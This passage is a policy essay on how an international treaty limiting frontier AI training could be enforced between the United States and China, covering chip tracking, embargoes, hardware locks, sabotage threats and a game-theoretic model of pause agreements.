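| 100,000 | 8 hours | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 1.7 million | 30 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks |

The draft lets anyone keep at most 16 AI chips unmonitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats 10,000 as a number that outsiders could detect, based on a single analysis. China almost certainly has well over 100,000, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had the computing power of 1.7 million in 2025.

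A state that cheated with hidden chips would therefore progress rather slowly. The greater danger is a government that expels the inspectors and takes over its own monitored data centres. Without any new chips, it could finish a training run a hundred times MIRI's ceiling within days or weeks.

Scher and colleagues considered stricter terms that would have required governments to destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

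### Could a council vote to stop Washington or Beijing?

Neither the UN Security Council nor the MIRI Council could order the United States or China to stop, because each country has a veto in both. Both bodies look much more effective against any other country. If the United States and China agreed that a Gulf state, for example, was training a forbidden model, they could cut off its chip supply and probably stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two to bring nearly all other states into the agreement.

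Removing the veto does little in a council of two, because if the accused state can't vote, its rival decides alone. A larger council could outvote one superpower, but it would have few means of its own to enforce the decision. American and Chinese companies together own at least three-quarters of AI computing power, and smaller American firms own much of the rest.

A better rule would let the technical staff order inspections and state whether a breach has happened, unless both superpowers objected. Like snapback, this reverses the veto, so one superpower could not block the staff alone. The United States could still refuse to let inspectors in, but everyone would know it had. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is extremely fast for diplomacy, but someone with OpenAI's chips could still finish a large training run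 in that time.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defence think tank near Washington, doubts that concern for reputation would restrain China. NIPP (2026) argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement, and therefore expects AI rules to hurt the United States more than China. American behaviour isn't reassuring either, since the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

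### Cutting off the chips

A chip embargo, the obvious automatic penalty, would do little to deter China because the United States has already imposed much of it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and tightened the limits again last month.

Negotiators could give China something to lose by lifting the chip restrictions when it joined and restoring them if it broke the agreement. However, the United States would have to trust its inspectors a great deal, because every chip it sold to China would add to the stock China could use after leaving.

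An embargo on the United States is hard to imagine, because Taiwan would have to stop selling chips to the country it relies on for protection against China. Even if Taiwan and every other supplier joined in, the five American companies would start with 71 per cent of the world's computing power, against 29 per cent for everyone else. If everyone else went on tripling their stock each year, they would need almost ten months to draw level, and in reality much longer, because they would have to do it without American chip designs.

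China could withhold rare earths instead, which worked well in 2025. But the resulting shortage of magnets wouldn't stop chips that are already running. American leaders would have to decide whether to accept months of closed car factories to get a model they might finish in weeks.

Supply controls, like the sanctions on Russia, would do more to slow a long violation than to stop a quick one.

### Switches inside the chips

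A switch that turns off existing chips would solve the problem of stocks. Scher and colleagues mention several versions in their notes on withdrawal but include none in the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres. Chip makers could build in a lock that needs regular approval from several countries, so the chips would stop if one country refused to renew. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

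The renewable lock is the most promising of these because nobody would have to vote for a penalty. The chips would stop by default, and a government would enforce the agreement by withholding its signature.

The lock would also let each superpower threaten the other's economy. In a dispute over Taiwan, China could threaten to shut down OpenAI's services, which about a billion people use. The United States could make the same threat against Chinese hospitals and factories that had come to depend on AI. A false alarm would also be costly, as it would be with a trade embargo. Negotiators might limit the lock to training and let chips keep running existing models, but that would require hardware that can reliably tell the two apart.

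The other weakness is that the owner physically holds the chips. A government with good engineers and several months could try to remove the locks before it broke the agreement, or could hide older chips that never had any. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that countries could get around remote checks on chips whose location nobody knows.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related device that would automatically lock or degrade a country's AI systems, weapons or financial systems if credible evidence showed that it had struck first. The country could try to evade the device by training new AI without it. Discovery of such AI could also be made a trigger, but enforcement would then depend again on detection.

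Tracking chips makes secret cheating very difficult, but it doesn't stop a government that cheats openly unless somebody is also able and willing to switch the chips off or destroy them. Supporters of tracking sometimes overstate what it can do. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an American-Chinese deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the deal as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to, because each would know where all the chips were.

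### What a guarantee could do

Neither the United States nor China has a stronger state to protect it from the other. Guarantees could help only third countries, such as Japan, South Korea or NATO members.

If China broke a deep limit on AI, US allies would be better placed than if it broke out of a nuclear-free world. The United States would still have its nuclear arsenal, so it could protect Japan from a China with more advanced AI as it does now. It could also share its own AI with its allies. This might keep them from starting programmes of their own when they heard that China had broken the agreement.

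The guarantee would be least useful to an ally if the United States were the violator, because a country like Japan could hardly ask Washington to enforce the limit against itself. Many allies would probably prefer an American lead to a Chinese one and say little, which would weaken any wider coalition against the United States.

### Attacking a nuclear power's data centres

The MIRI draft and MAIM both ultimately rely on a threat to destroy the violator's equipment. The strikes on Iran probably delayed its nuclear program by a year or two, and a delay like that would matter more in AI, where the leading countries are only months apart.

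But the United States and China would each be attacking a country with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be the first attack by a foreign government on the American mainland since the Second World War, and a president might respond by striking China. The United States would have promised in Article XII not to retaliate, but by then it would already have broken the agreement's most important promise.

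Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they do less damage and work only against weak defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, argues that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep everyone out. The paper adds that deterrence requires clear red lines and leaders with the will to act, and that governments have usually resorted to sabotage in wartime.

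*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies succeed in securing their projects, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a country spying on a rival's offices and phones could probably find some way in. Their case is strong for today's large companies, which have thousands of staff, but weaker for a secret government project that had prepared for sabotage from the start.

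An attack would also have to come early. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it afterwards. The largest openly published models are files of about one terabyte, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. Once a government has copied its model, nobody can be sure of destroying every copy, and the government couldn't prove that it had deleted them all. Enforcers in a nuclear-free world could at least hope to find and dismantle a handful of bombs.

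The enforcer might therefore have two or three weeks between noticing a training run and losing the chance to stop it. A leader with that little time, uncertain evidence and a nuclear-armed opponent would probably hesitate. A ruler planning a violation could count on some hesitation, though the consequences could be terrible if he were wrong.

### Restarting the race

The other power could resume its own training without needing allies, a vote or an attack on anyone's territory. This is the AI version of the threat to rearm, and like that threat, it works only if the other power can catch up before the violator benefits from its lead.

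Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Seven months is short by the standards of nuclear programmes, and China has thousands of skilled researchers. But its companies have much less computing power, and some of their progress comes from learning what American companies have done. If the United States resumed in secret and published nothing, China would lose that help.

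In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model in which two countries have agreed to pause for 36 months. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Each government pays for monitoring. If one catches the other training in secret, it restarts its own programme, which is the only penalty.

At the beginning, a cheating follower would need twelve months to catch the paused leader. This is longer than the six-month gap because, in Gan's baseline, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to a year to notice and respond.

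The follower's catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a government cheats, the faster it can move. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. With less time to catch a cheat, each side has to monitor more intensively. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after about 19 months, at which point monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth and the countries stop paying for it.

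The date also depends a good deal on other assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If governments needed two months to restart their programmes, the agreement would last 10.9 months. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years.

A smaller gap between the two countries would make a limit harder to sustain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If the two countries were level, a cheat would be ahead from the first day, and monitoring could deter it only if it needed a lead of some size before it could do anything decisive. Under Gan's formula for this case, with his other numbers unchanged, an agreement between equals could not start if a six-month lead were decisive. It would last about 12 months if the cheat needed a year's lead,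 and about 23 months if it needed eighteen months.

Negotiators could make the agreement last longer by limiting the total number of chips as well as the size of training runs. The MIRI draft would track new chips and ban research into more efficient ones, but it does not limit how many a country may own. Gan suggests that both countries do safety research during the pause, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In his example, this research extends the agreement to month 25.5.

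### How frightened do the governments have to be?

Iklé's objection to merely restoring the previous situation also applies to restarting a race. In Gan's model, a return to racing is a punishment mainly because racing is dangerous. He assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. A government that doubted the danger would have less reason to fear a return to racing.

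The table reworks his example for governments with other beliefs. Like his example, it assumes that the risk during a pause is 10 per cent and that one country racing alone adds a third as much risk as both racing. The middle column shows the shortest catch-up time at which an agreement could hold.

| Believed risk of catastrophe if both race | Catch-up time needed (months) | Would the other side restart? |
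|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | Yes |
| 25% | 17 | Yes |
| 40% | 6.9 | Yes |
| 50% | 3.9 | Yes |
| 60% | None is enough | No |

The follower needs twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause, so an agreement would fail immediately if the governments put the risk of catastrophe from a race at 10 or 25 per cent. They wouldn't fear a race enough to be deterred from cheating. The agreement would also fail at 60 per cent, because a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join in and make a catastrophe more likely, and the rival would know this.

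With these numbers, the threat to restart works only if both governments put the risk between about 30 and 55 per cent. The exact limits mean little, because Gan says no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control. But other values would also produce limits of this kind. The people who most want an agreement tend to think the race most dangerous, and they would have the most trouble threatening to rejoin it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

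The threat to resume the AI race would also restrain the two powers unequally. In a nuclear-free world, the threat to rearm would probably restrain the United States best. But the United States is ahead in AI, so it would lose less than China by returning to a race it expects to win. China might be easier to deter, because it would be returning to a race in which the United States has more chips and a seven-month lead. The United States would also have up to a year to respond if China cheated.

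China's best chance of deterring the United States would be to narrow the gap in AI, but that would also make Washington more nervous about Chinese cheating. American export controls are meant to keep the gap wide, and they make China's threat to resume AI development less convincing.

### Could a lead become permanent?

The hardest disagreement is over how much a few months' lead would matter. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. If that made research ten times faster, a country with a seven-month lead could make progress that would have taken almost six years at the old speed before its rival reached the same point. The rival would then speed up too, but it might be too late. On this view, the violator has to be stopped in the first weeks, so sabotage is the only penalty fast enough.

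Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that cheating would help, at least if the follower is the one that cheats. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI in the model first, 3.6 months after the pause ends on schedule. This is because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is much slower. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The leader is in a stronger position, and the model simply assumes that the leader's own cheating would take twelve months to become decisive.

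A state that fell behind in AI could still destroy its rival's cities with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear-free world, a state without bombs could not do that to one that had broken out. The United States could have much better AI than China for several years and still not dare to attack it. That would give China longer to catch up and lower the value of the lead that tempted the United States to cheat.

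Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might remove this protection by finding submarines, locating mobile missile launchers or running a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Nobody knows whether any of these is possible, or how soon. If one were, the slower country would see that it was losing its deterrent and would have to decide whether to attack before the deterrent was gone.
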